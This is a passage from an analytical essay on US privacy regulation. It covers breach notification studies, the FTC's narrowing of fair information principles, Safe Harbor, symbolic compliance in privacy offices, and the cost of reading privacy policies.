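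If a thief had instead taken an unencrypted company laptop holding the same customers' names and Social Security numbers, Gateway would have had to notify every Californian whose data was on it, even if the thief had wiped the disk and sold the machine. The notification law covers exposure to outsiders. It is useful against identity theft, but it does not govern what the company itself does with the data.

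### What notification achieved

Breach notification could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close accounts, and companies can invest in security to avoid having to send one. Researchers have tested both, with conflicting results.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008), the first major study of the question, found no statistically significant effect. The version published in 2011 had more data, using complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, grouped by state and half-year. It compared states before and after they adopted the laws, allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. It also reported that breaches caused at most about 35% of the identity thefts with a known source. Together,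 these figures imply that the laws reduced identity theft as a whole by only about 2%.

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, compared changes in states that adopted a notification law with changes in states that had not. They found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no longer-term decrease in the misuse of data. The result on breach numbers is hard to interpret because, as Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out, a notification law reveals breaches that companies would otherwise have kept quiet, so the recorded number can rise even if security improves. The finding on misuse is less affected by this problem, so it is stronger evidence against the laws.

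Kesari, a law professor, asked instead which provisions affected the rate of identity-theft reports. He compared states that adopted a provision with weighted combinations of states without it, chosen to match the adopters' earlier rates. He treated any later difference in rates as the provision's effect.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
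| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit | −9.3% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice when encrypted data are taken with the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

These estimates suggest that notice works better when it also reaches someone with more expertise and resources than the average consumer. However, the estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The comparison group for the time limit matched the adopting states much less closely than the other comparison groups did, and a different set of states adopted each provision. Kesari and Romanosky both relied on complaints to the FTC, so their similar figures for the basic duty are not fully independent. The increase in the last row may partly reflect people reporting more thefts after receiving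 more notices, although Kesari found no strong evidence of that.

The second mechanism is companies' fear of losing customers, but a study of Home Depot found no evidence that customers left after a breach. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the home-improvement chain. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined debit-card sales at 302 of its stores over 20 weeks. It compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival chain, with 114 that were not, on the reasoning that angry customers could leave only if they had somewhere else to go. After the breach was disclosed, sales at the two groups did not detectably diverge.

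The sales estimate was imprecise, with a margin of error that allows for a fall of around 16%. The estimate for customer visits was more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The design also could not detect a loss that affected all the stores equally. Still, Home Depot mentioned the costs of liability, litigation and repairs in its warning to investors, but not lost customers, which is consistent with the result.

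Solove and Hartzog's *Breached!* (2022) offers a broader explanation for the disappointing results. In Kesari's summary, they argue that data security law fails because it concentrates on the organisations that suffer breaches and neglects the companies that make vulnerable software or devices. The law therefore responds to breaches without addressing some of their causes. At Home Depot, intruders got in with a supplier's stolen login and then installed malware on the cash registers, and notifying cardholders would not have fixed either weakness.

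The criticism applies better to notification laws than to security law as a whole. California also requires businesses to maintain reasonable security, as do many FTC settlements. But such duties can be challenged as too vague, the ground on which a court overturned the LabMD order. Notification laws largely avoid this problem.

### How central were breaches?

By number of cases, breaches were not the centre of the FTC's own work. Its staff report of December 2010 gives these totals for the main kinds of harm-based enforcement:

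| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Spam | 96 |
| Do Not Call (telemarketing) | 64 |
| Data security | 29 |
| Spyware | 15 |
| Children's privacy | 15 |

Data security accounted for 13% of the total, and spam and telemarketing for almost three-quarters. But security cases could be large. ChoicePoint alone paid $15 million, compared with almost $60 million from all 64 telemarketing cases.

These figures cover one agency up to 2010 and do not measure how companies divided their privacy budgets or staff time. They also leave out most of the work that notification laws create, because a company has to investigate a breach and send notices whether or not a regulator brings a case. The FTC brought its 29 data security cases over almost a decade. The California committee reported that the state's Attorney General was notified of more than 2,200 breaches between the start of 2021 and early 2025,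 or about ten a week.

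## Who drove the narrowing of privacy, and why?

The short list of principles is older than the surveys that made it prominent. In October 1995 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, recommended a voluntary framework for telephone and online services based on notice and consent. The FTC held a public workshop the following June. According to *General Practices and Concerns*, part of the staff report on that workshop, participants agreed on what self-regulation had to contain but differed greatly on how to implement it. The report, released in January 1997, recognised four elements: notice, choice, security and access. The FTC did not start counting privacy policies until March 1998.

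### The Clinton administration

The Clinton administration wanted online commerce to grow and feared that governments would regulate it too early. On 1 July 1997 it published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that "the private sector should lead" (reprinted in Reagle, 1997, *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"*). President Clinton directed federal agencies to act accordingly in a memorandum (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, described the framework as a government commitment not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

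For privacy, the framework adopted principles that a government working group had drawn up in 1995, building on the OECD's. These still called for accurate, timely, complete and relevant data, and for redress when improper use harmed someone. But the framework described them as resting on "awareness and choice". Companies would disclose what they did, customers would decide whether to deal with them, and competition would provide the remaining protection. The framework proposed no general law to secure accuracy or redress.

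The administration took a different approach to copyright, announcing in the same document that it was drafting legislation to carry out two new copyright treaties. Senator Ernest Hollings later complained that companies that had asked Congress to protect their music and software online then argued that technology changed too fast for a privacy law.

The government did promise in the framework to reconsider if self-regulation failed. Magaziner took a softer line at one conference, saying that the government would "lobby" companies to respect privacy, according to American Banker's *U.S. Softens Its Tough On-Line Privacy Stand*. But in June 1998 he said that future regulation could depend on how well industry handled privacy in the coming months, according to InternetNews' *Magaziner Addresses New Media Association* (1998). Companies therefore had good reason to quickly produce visible results,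 such as posted privacy policies.

### The Online Privacy Alliance

The Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of companies and trade associations formed in 1998, wanted self-regulation backed by existing law. Its adviser, Christine Varney, had warned companies when she was an FTC commissioner that legislation would follow if they did not regulate themselves. On the day Pitofsky told a House subcommittee that industry had until the end of 1998, Varney presented the Alliance's plan for outside enforcement to the same subcommittee, as InternetNews reported in *Privacy Alliance Responds to FTC Pressure*. The Alliance also commissioned the 1999 survey of the top 100 sites, one of two surveys the FTC relied on when it decided against legislation that July.

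The Online Privacy Alliance's *Privacy Guidelines Commentary* (1998) shows how a limit on collecting data could become a requirement to describe the collection. The alliance's guideline on notice required a company to state what data it collected, how it used them and who else might receive them. The commentary claimed that this combined several OECD principles, including collection limitation, purpose specification and use limitation. But the guideline only made a company describe what it collected, whereas the OECD text limits what an organisation may collect. A separate guideline let people opt out of unrelated uses, with some exceptions. The commentary also suggested that good notices could often replace giving people access to their data.

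In other respects the Alliance asked for more than the FTC later did. Its guidelines told companies to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate, complete and timely, a duty missing from the law the FTC proposed in 2000. The commentary also ruled out defining a purpose as "any related business purpose now known or hereafter discovered by us". For children under 13, it accepted that a site should collect only what a game or other activity needed.

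Enforcement was much weaker. The Alliance favoured seals, which were badges a website could display if it joined a programme with a complaints procedure. A company could show that it followed its own policy by assessing itself or letting the seal operator review it. By 2000, only 8% of the busy sites in the FTC's random sample displayed a seal.

Several such schemes did not last. Gellman and Dixon (2011), in *Many Failures*, date the first wave of privacy self-regulation from 1997 to 2007. One group, formed by companies that sold information for identifying or locating people, closed in 2001. It cited a new law that did not cover its members, according to the World Privacy Forum's *WPF Responds to FTC's Report on Privacy* (2011). The Forum, an advocacy group, thinks the schemes had few members and little enforcement but still kept regulators away. The timing fits that view, although programmes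 can also close because they cost money and attract few customers.

### The argument inside the FTC

Without a general privacy statute, the FTC had to rely on its power to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices. A 1975 law required a slow procedure with extra hearings for those rules. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress to let it make online privacy rules by the ordinary, quicker procedure. It would define "reasonable access" and "adequate security" later, and it acknowledged that reasonable access might sometimes mean no access.

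Commissioner Orson Swindle called this a blank cheque. He complained mainly that the majority had not compared the costs of a law with its benefits. He cited press reports that small sites had stopped serving children because the new children's privacy rules cost too much. One lawyer put the cost to her clients at $60,000 to $100,000 a year. Giving customers access to their files was risky as well as costly, because a site that misidentified the person asking would hand the file to a stranger. Web companies had told the FTC's advisory committee that fewer than 1% of customers who were offered access used it.

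Swindle also attacked the majority's evidence of benefits. The FTC had cited a forecast that privacy fears could cost up to $18 billion in online sales by 2002. He found that the forecast assumed industry would do nothing and the government would pass a privacy law, which would confirm consumers' fears, so it was a poor argument for passing one. He wanted no legislation yet, but if Congress insisted, he wanted a law that went "no further than Notice".

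Commissioner Thomas Leary wanted a privacy law that covered shops as well as websites. In *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), his statement to the Senate, he argued that Congress should generally require only clear and comparable notices. He warned that a duty to let people review and correct all their data could mean "vast expense for trivial benefit". He also thought that requiring choice was complicated, since a customer who withholds purchase data from a supermarket can hardly expect the discount offered in exchange for it. Leary would have reserved substantive rules for particular kinds of data or uses where the risk of harm was great.

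His precedent was the FTC's guides on environmental advertising, which governed only what companies claimed about their products. According to later public comments, the guides had also encouraged manufacturers to improve the products. Jason Catlett, who ran a website that helped people stop junk mail and telemarketing, doubted that privacy would work the same way. He told senators that no bookseller would advertise that it let customers choose whether their phone numbers were sold. An opt-out system cost money to build and reduced income from selling data.

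Swindle was right that the FTC had not shown that the benefits of its proposal exceeded the costs, but his own cost figures were limited, and he acknowledged that he could not carry out a full analysis. Leary recognised that personal information cannot be retrieved once it has spread, and he gave this as a reason to require better notices. It is arguably a stronger reason to limit collection, since a notice does little for someone who misunderstands it.

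The dispute was over whether a general law should contain four principles or one. Neither the majority's proposal nor the two commissioners' alternatives included a general limit on collection.

### Congress, privacy advocates and the idea of control

The main Senate bills also stayed close to the FTC's list. According to FTC testimony, the Online Privacy Protection Act of 1999 combined notice, choice, access and security with a safe harbour for companies that followed approved industry guidelines. Hollings introduced a stronger bill in May 2000, with ten co-sponsors. It required companies to get consent before collecting or using personal information online, let individuals sue, and overrode state internet privacy laws.

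The Senate Commerce Committee's *To Review the Federal Trade Commission's Survey of Privacy Policies* (2003), the record of a hearing on 25 May 2000, shows a divided response. Hollings said that Congress had "toyed with the problem long enough", while Senator Ted Stevens warned against haste. Varney, speaking for the Alliance, opposed giving any agency broad authority over the internet. Congress did not pass a general law, and by October 2001 the FTC, under Muris, no longer wanted one. Industry opposition, the split among the commissioners and the change of leadership all worked against a law, but we cannot tell from the hearing which mattered most.

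At the same hearing, Catlett said that the four principles left out affirmative consent and the OECD's limit on using data for new purposes. He imagined a telephone company, Orwell Long Distance, that used speech recognition to pick keywords out of customers' calls and sold the results to telemarketers. The company could meet all four principles by posting a policy (notice), offering a freephone number for opting out (choice), letting customers update their addresses (access) and encrypting the lists it sold (security).

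Not all advocates put the emphasis there. Jerry Berman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the committee that people expected a merchant to collect only the information a sale required and to use it only for that sale. But he presented the pending bills mainly as ways to "empower users to protect their rights", with notices that people could understand and act on. His organisation called for all eight principles nine years later.

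The idea of privacy as individual control had a long academic history. Alan Westin, a scholar of law and politics, gave it its best-known form in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He defined privacy as the claim of people, groups and institutions to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. By 2000 the language of control was common on both sides of the debate. Hollings said his bill gave "consumers, not companies, control over their personal information". Westin had also become an authority on consumer opinion. The FTC's 2000 report cited his finding that 61% of American internet users had refused to buy something because of privacy concerns.

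### Safe Harbor

The European Union had a stronger bargaining position than American advocates, because it could stop data from crossing the Atlantic. Its 1995 directive barred transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The Clinton administration's framework had promised to seek European criteria "sufficiently flexible to accommodate our approach". The result, in July 2000, was Safe Harbor, under which American companies could receive European data if they committed themselves to seven principles:

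- **Notice:** tell people what the company collects and how it uses the data.
- **Choice:** let people opt out of disclosure to third parties and of incompatible new uses, with opt-in for sensitive data.
- **Onward transfer:** pass data only to organisations that protect them adequately.
- **Security:** take reasonable precautions against loss and misuse.
- **Data integrity:** keep data relevant and reliable for their purpose.
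- **Access:** let people see, correct or delete their data.
- **Enforcement:** provide ways to settle complaints and check compliance.

The data integrity principle also barred companies from processing data in ways incompatible with the purposes they had collected it for or those the person had later authorised. This gave European customers a version of the purpose limit that the FTC had left off its list for Americans.

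To join, a company certified to the Commerce Department that it followed the principles, and it had to renew that certification every year. It could verify its own compliance or hire an outside assessor, and it had to name a body to handle disputes. The FTC could treat a false claim as deception, and in 2011 it obtained an order against a California online retailer that had falsely claimed to be certified.

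These checks missed a lot. In 2008 the Australian consultancy Galexia examined the Commerce Department's list of 1,597 organisations. After it removed duplicates and lapsed entries, 1,109 remained, and only 348 of those met even the most basic requirements. It also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed to be members. Some published policies were only one to three sentences long.

The Court of Justice of the European Union struck Safe Harbor down on 6 October 2015, mainly because its principles bound companies but not American authorities, and companies had to disregard them when they conflicted with national security or other legal demands. The case began after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, when Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data. The court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications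 compromised the essence of the right to private life. It did not reject self-certification as such, but said that such a system needed effective ways to detect and punish violations.

### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for the narrowing, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
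| Industry pressure | Costly principles disappear after companies object | Officials' drafts and letters from 1995 to 1998 |
| Limits of the FTC's powers | The FTC seeks a fuller list when it can propose a law | Its requests to Congress |
| Belief in individual control | Even critics of industry ask mainly for choice, and limits survive where people cannot choose | Advocates' proposals and the rules for children |
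| The pull of what can be measured | Principles disappear after attempts to count them | The dates of the lists and the surveys |

The FTC relied heavily on posted policies because its powers were limited, but those limits do not explain why it chose the four principles it did. In 2000 it could have asked Congress for any principle, and it asked for the same four. Its reliance on posted policies was also partly a choice. In his testimony *Balancing Privacy and Innovation*, Szoka (2012), the head of a think tank sceptical of new regulation, argued that the FTC could have done more with its power over unfair practices. He suspected that it lacked technical staff and resources more than legal authority.

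Measurement can't have caused the limit on collection to be dropped, because the four elements were in place more than a year before the first survey. Measurement mattered more later, when the FTC began to score notice and choice separately. It may also have affected the scope of the proposed law. Leary observed that the FTC had surveyed only websites and then asked for a law covering only websites, which he called "thinking upside down".

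Belief in individual control best explains what was on the list. The NTIA started from notice and consent in 1995, and Hollings and Berman, who both wanted legislation, spoke of giving people control. The treatment of children also fits this explanation. The 1997 framework noted that children might be unable to understand privacy concerns, and Congress did limit the collection of their information. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the Alliance had accepted the same limit for children and few companies would have wanted to oppose it in public. The idea of individual control also can't explain the timing alone, since it was already familiar when the HEW committee wrote its broader code in 1973. The administration's preference for market solutions probably gave the idea much more influence in the 1990s.

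Industry pressure explains the lack of a general law better than it explains the contents of the list. Companies organised against legislation, offered an alternative whenever the threat of a law grew, and paid for surveys that showed progress. Yet the Alliance's own guidelines kept a duty of data quality that the FTC dropped. Safe Harbor suggests that bargaining power mattered too, because companies accepted a limit on incompatible uses when they needed access to European data. Companies may also have influenced the list before the Alliance existed, through the 1996 workshop or in private. The evidence lacks the documents officials wrote between 1995 and 1998, which could show whether officials dropped a limit on collection because companies objected or never seriously considered one.

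## How does a legal duty become paperwork inside a company?

After lawmakers adopt a rule, each company's lawyers, compliance staff and engineers have to decide what it requires in practice. Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes how their decisions can gradually become the accepted meaning of the law. Edelman developed the theory from American employment discrimination law, where companies have built compliance programmes since the 1960s.

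### How judges came to trust company procedures

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work, but it does not define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, set out to explain why women and minorities were still underrepresented when virtually every company had an antidiscrimination policy. The explanation has six stages:

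1. Congress passes an ambiguous law. Employers have to decide for themselves what satisfies it, and any procedural rules let them point to the steps they have taken instead of the results.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers tell executives what the law means. They tend to present it as a risk of lawsuits, which also makes their own advice more valuable.
3. The company creates policies, training, diversity offices and grievance procedures. Some of these work well, but a diversity officer may have no power and a review board may reject every complaint.
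4. Managers apply the law through these structures, and business aims begin to shape it. In management writing on diversity, for example, differences in dress and communication style came to count alongside race and sex.
5. Employees become less likely to enforce their rights. Some take the procedures as proof that the company is fair, and those who do sue end up arguing about the procedures.
6. Judges accept the structures as evidence that the company obeyed the law, which gives other employers a reason to copy them.

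Policies, training and records that display obedience to a law without securing its aim are known as symbolic compliance.

The law on sexual harassment shows how the last stage can develop. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that having a grievance procedure did not automatically protect an employer, but suggested that a better procedure might have helped. In two decisions in 1998 it turned this suggestion into a formal defence, which applies if the employer took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book, Dobbin complains that judges can now ignore evidence of widespread harassment, look for a grievance procedure and "check the box". The Supreme Court's test requires more than that, since a sham procedure is unlikely to count as reasonable care, but the test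 works only if judges examine the procedure.

Many judges treated a company's structure as evidence against discrimination without properly examining whether it worked. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) looked for this deference in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when plaintiffs had little clout and when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives.

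Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that judges deferred to employers in 20% to 30% of trial-court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. In one case from 2000, the employer's policy told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, whom the plaintiff was accusing, and gave no assurance against retaliation. The court still ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

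Krieger and colleagues also modeled employees' odds of winning anything. In their statistical model, the odds were about two-thirds lower for each structure the judge accepted without scrutiny, and about 70% lower for each structure the judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined structure therefore helped employers almost as much as an examined one, and judges accepted nearly twice as many structures without scrutiny as they examined and approved.

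These figures do not prove that the procedures changed the verdicts, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited its procedures afterwards. But the pattern held when Krieger and colleagues compared opinions by the same judge. It also held in a set of rulings where judges may not draw inferences against the employee, so judges are less likely to have deliberately used the procedures as an excuse there. Some of these employees may still have had weak cases and offered little evidence against the procedures.

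Company structures can also work. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which found that agreements with targets and timetables for hiring or promotion increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) points out that managerial versions of a law are not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. The 2006 study suggests that one condition is having someone hold the company to a measurable result.

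### Display, auditing and the accountants' criteria

Companies may have good reasons to keep structures that achieve little. In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the offices and procedures society expects because these bring legitimacy and support. The procedures often interfere with daily work, so the organisation keeps the two apart and avoids inspecting the work too closely. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, since the staff of a complaints office may believe in their work while the rest of the company carries on as before.

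Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a different danger in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor needs records to check and criteria to check them against, so an organisation that expects an audit has to produce both, and may reorganise its work to do so. Because the work is often too complicated to inspect, auditors tend to check the organisation's system of controls instead. Power thought the audit might stay separate from the real work, much as Meyer and Rowan described, or might come to control the work, so that staff pursued whatever the auditor measured.

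The American and Canadian institutes of accountants wrote their own privacy criteria and published them as the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, a framework for company privacy programmes. Four of the ten principles match the FTC's principles of notice, choice, access and security. The other six cover how the company runs its privacy programme, what data it collects, how it uses and eventually destroys that data, whom it shares it with, how accurate it is, and how the company checks and enforces its own rules.

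The framework breaks its principles into more than seventy objectives with measurable criteria. It is much broader than the FTC's list, but its overall objective is that a company handle personal information according to the commitments in its own privacy notice and the accountants' criteria.

Suppose a retailer uses every customer's purchase history to guess who is ill. Its privacy notice says that it collects purchase histories for "marketing and product improvement" and deletes them after ten years. An accountant can check that the notice is on the website, that the database holds only the kinds of data listed, that customers had the choices they were promised, and that the company deletes old records on time. The retailer could do well on all these points. It is much harder to write a measurable criterion for whether the retailer should be guessing at illnesses at all, and the notice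 is broad enough to allow it.

These checks are still useful because they could expose a retailer that secretly kept the data for twenty years, or one that had no idea where its data was. But the accountants' framework shows that a checklist can cover nearly all the old principles and still let the company set many of the limits it is measured against.

### What Waldman found in privacy offices

Waldman, a law professor, argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that privacy law is going through Edelman's six stages. He interviewed privacy officers, lawyers, engineers and compliance software vendors, many of whom he met at industry conferences. He also sent out a survey, watched webinars and product demonstrations, read trade journals, and drew on an earlier series of interviews that took twenty months.

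This method can show how people in the business think and what some of them do, but not how common those views and practices are. Waldman found some of his interviewees through other interviewees, many spoke anonymously, and several of his findings rest on a handful of people. Because people tend to describe themselves favourably in surveys, he also studied the industry's own webinars and journals to try to reduce that bias. He did not measure whether companies with more paperwork protected people's data better or worse.

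Waldman found ambiguous terms in both European and American privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018, requires data protection "by design and by default" but leaves companies to work out much of what that means. It requires "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data, but doesn't make the difference clear. The FTC had similarly accused companies of failing to disclose their practices "adequately" without defining the word. The law professor Margot Kaminski replies that vague terms in the GDPR are supposed to become clearer as regulators issue guidance. Waldman worries that companies will have settled on their own interpretations by then.

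The GDPR addresses risks to the people whose data a company holds, and the privacy professionals Waldman asked all knew this. But a deputy general counsel in Silicon Valley said many of the programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits, bad publicity or having to testify before Congress. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the profession's trade body, had promoted collecting less data as a way to reduce corporate risk. Presenting privacy as a corporate risk can help, because the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, and executives who would ignore a principle may respond to the threat of a fine. It helps less with harmful practices that are unlikely to lead to one.

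In the later book *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman argues that many privacy professionals see company-friendly ideas of privacy as common sense. On this account, a well-meaning privacy officer can narrow the law without intending to.

Waldman (2018) had already argued that privacy must be a priority for the people who design products, but his interviews suggested that for many engineers it was not. Privacy officers often spoke of keeping customers' trust, while many engineers thought mainly about offering users choices and made privacy decisions case by case. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Another engineer, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, thought that the privacy team did not want to get in the way, because "nobody wants to stop creativity". These former employees' memories of particular teams show how a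 review can take place and leave a record without anyone expecting it to change the product, though they cannot show how either company worked as a whole.

Software vendors offered to automate much of the paperwork. The IAPP's directory of privacy technology companies grew from 51 in 2017 to 192 in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect. One company promised compliance "in record time" with the "GDPR Accelerator" it sold, and others offered templates or help preparing for audits. Software is well suited to tracking where data is stored or answering customers' requests for access, but much less suited to deciding whether a new use of the data is fair.

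The records can also protect a company against the people whose data it holds. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with one executive's remark that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Waldman thinks a large file of assessments may discourage customers and regulators from pursuing a complaint. The paperwork may also reassure customers too easily. He cites a survey by the communication scholar Joseph Turow and colleagues in which more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy did not share their information. But the GDPR requires some of these records, and a regulator can use an accurate log to find out what went wrong.

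Waldman has the least evidence for the final stage, in which courts and regulators accept the paperwork as compliance. He acknowledges that the new laws were too recent to judge. The GDPR requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer and to assess the impact of risky projects in advance, and he warns that both could become empty formalities. But these requirements don't show that courts or regulators accept a bad assessment as compliance. The FTC's reliance on outside assessors is a better test of his claim.

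### Assessments and seals

When the FTC settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to have its privacy programme assessed every two years by a "qualified, objective, independent third-party". The assessor describes the company's privacy controls, explains how they suit its size and activities, and certifies that they are working. Waldman distinguishes this assessment from an audit, in which the auditor examines evidence and reaches an independent conclusion. An assessment may rest on statements by the company's managers, who can also help set the goals against which the assessor judges the company.

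Google's first assessment, which covered October 2011 to April 2012, shows the difference. The FTC's order required Google to identify reasonably foreseeable privacy risks. The assessor reported, in almost the same words, that Google had a process for doing so, and cited Google's own answers as the evidence. The assessor concluded that Google's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected people's privacy. Waldman was working from a redacted copy, so the assessor may have done testing that the public could not see, but outsiders still could not tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

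Facebook agreed to similar assessments in 2011. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, later obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, which an outside developer had gathered through a quiz app. Facebook knew about the transfer by the end of 2015, but the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers still found Facebook's privacy controls effective in its assessment for the two years to February 2017.

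Waldman blames the reliance on managers' statements, which he says allowed Facebook to lie routinely to the FTC, and cites the FTC's July 2019 complaint against the company. An assessor could also confirm that a company has a procedure for supervising outside apps without tracing what any particular app did with the data. In either case, the FTC could receive a favourable report when the data had already reached people who should not have had it.

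Facebook settled the 2019 case for $5 billion and accepted a stricter order that requires its executives to personally certify compliance. Waldman objects that assessors can still rely entirely on documents Facebook gives them. But when the FTC announced the settlement, it said that assessors must gather and test evidence themselves and must not rely primarily on managers' assertions. The order therefore seems stronger than Waldman suggests, although an assessor who tests a company's systems still depends on the company for access.

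Privacy seals offered consumers a similar assurance. TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, awarded its seal to websites whose privacy policies met certain standards. Waldman argues that the FTC lent the seal some authority in 2000 by mentioning it in a complaint against Toysmart, an online toy shop that held one. This is weak evidence that the FTC deferred to the seal, because the agency was suing Toysmart for trying to sell customer data it had promised never to share, which if anything showed that a seal did not guarantee good conduct.

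In 2014 the FTC took action against TRUSTe for failing to check every site that held its seal each year, as it had promised. The case was again about a broken promise, so a seal company that promised fewer checks would have been harder to challenge.

### Privacy officers who benefited from ambiguity

In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion about what happens inside companies. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the profession had named as leaders. Several of the American officers regarded the law as a minimum and described themselves as stewards of their customers' data. Bamberger and Mulligan found that these companies were paying more attention to avoiding uses of data that would violate consumers' expectations, in addition to notice and consent.

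They credited this partly to the flexibility of American regulation. The FTC could object to practices that no rule specifically prohibited, and journalists and privacy advocates could embarrass a company that had broken no law. Executives could not protect themselves with a fixed checklist, so they needed someone who could anticipate what would cause trouble. This gave privacy officers influence over decisions that a routine compliance department might never have seen.

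Bamberger and Mulligan later extended their research to Europe. They told Solove in an interview that they spoke to privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain, and to engineers and others in the same companies. According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, the more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended towards compliance processes rather than privacy practices built into the business. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prevent symbolic compliance simply by writing clearer rules. However, the comparison covers only a few countries, which differ in many other ways, including their business cultures and the powers of their regulators.

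The choice of interviewees probably explains some of the disagreement with Waldman. Officers with a reputation as leaders are likely to have more influence than most, and they have reason to describe their work favourably. Waldman's interviews with engineers suggest that even a committed privacy officer may not affect a product's design. But his sample was no more representative, and he accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers.

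The two accounts conflict more directly over whether ambiguity helps. Several of Waldman's interviewees wanted more specific rules. One chief privacy officer said that clear guidance would make it possible to tell executives "we have to do this". A former chief privacy officer said that a chief executive might ignore a privacy officer who pushed too hard and exclude the office from important decisions. One possible explanation is that ambiguity helps officers whom executives already trust, while those with less influence need a definite rule to cite. Both sets of interviews fit this explanation, but neither study tested it.

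Privacy professionals are now also moving into AI governance, the work of deciding how an organisation may develop and use AI. The IAPP introduced a professional certificate in the subject in 2024, which suggests that it expects demand for such staff but does not show how many companies have put their privacy offices in charge of AI. In companies that have, staff who learned to manage privacy through impact assessments, vendor templates and audit records may well apply the same tools to AI. Whether that narrows the work probably depends on how much influence they have over the engineers.

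## Do checkable rules protect people?

A narrow rule that companies follow may protect people better than a broad principle that nobody can apply, so people did not necessarily lose protection each time a principle dropped off the list. Breach notification is one of the most checkable privacy duties, but it seems to have reduced identity theft slightly or not at all. Researchers have also tested privacy notices and consent banners. Outside privacy, surgeons, nursing-home inspectors and military engineers have worked with both short lists and broad duties, with conflicting results.

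### The time it takes to read privacy policies

A notice can inform people's choices only if they read it. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated in 2008 how long an American would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year. They measured the policies of 75 popular sites and took the number of sites from Nielsen's audience figures:

- **Time per policy:** 2,514 words at 250 words a minute is about 10 minutes.
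- **Sites per year:** 467 visited at work and 995 at home make 1,462.
- **Total:** 1,462 policies at 10 minutes each take about 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day.

Using shorter or longer policies and different site counts, they got a range of 181 to 304 hours. Skimming each policy for the answer to one simple question would still take 154 hours. (Their conclusion gives 201 hours for reading, which does not match their own table.)

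The number of sites is the weakest part of the calculation. Nielsen had only weekly and monthly counts, so McDonald and Cranor assumed that people return to the same sites from month to month about as often as they do from week to week. But even with half as many sites, reading the policies would take about 120 hours.

Policies have since become longer. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) repeated the calculation with a larger collection of policies and the same 1,462 sites. It estimated the total reading time at 190 hours for 2008 and more than 400 for 2021, when an average policy took 17 minutes to read.

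Few people try to read privacy policies. *Bolder is Better* (2021) describes an experiment with a fictitious social network in which only 26% of participants read the privacy policy. The average time spent on its 7,977 words was one minute and 14 seconds, though a college graduate would need about 28 minutes to read them.

Reading more privacy policies might not have helped people much. Rothchild (2018) compared the 25 most-visited commercial websites and found that all collected the visitor's location, 24 let advertising networks collect data and 23 shared data with third parties. The ten leading apps he examined had similar practices. Someone who had spent 244 hours reading policies would have found almost no popular site with better practices to switch to.

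Privacy policies can still protect people who never read them, because journalists and regulators can hold companies to what they promised.

### Consent banners and the reject button

European law requires websites to get consent before storing cookies they do not strictly need. Regulators generally hold that refusing should be as easy as accepting, although they disagree on some design details. Websites ask for consent through cookie banners, which researchers can count and experiment on.

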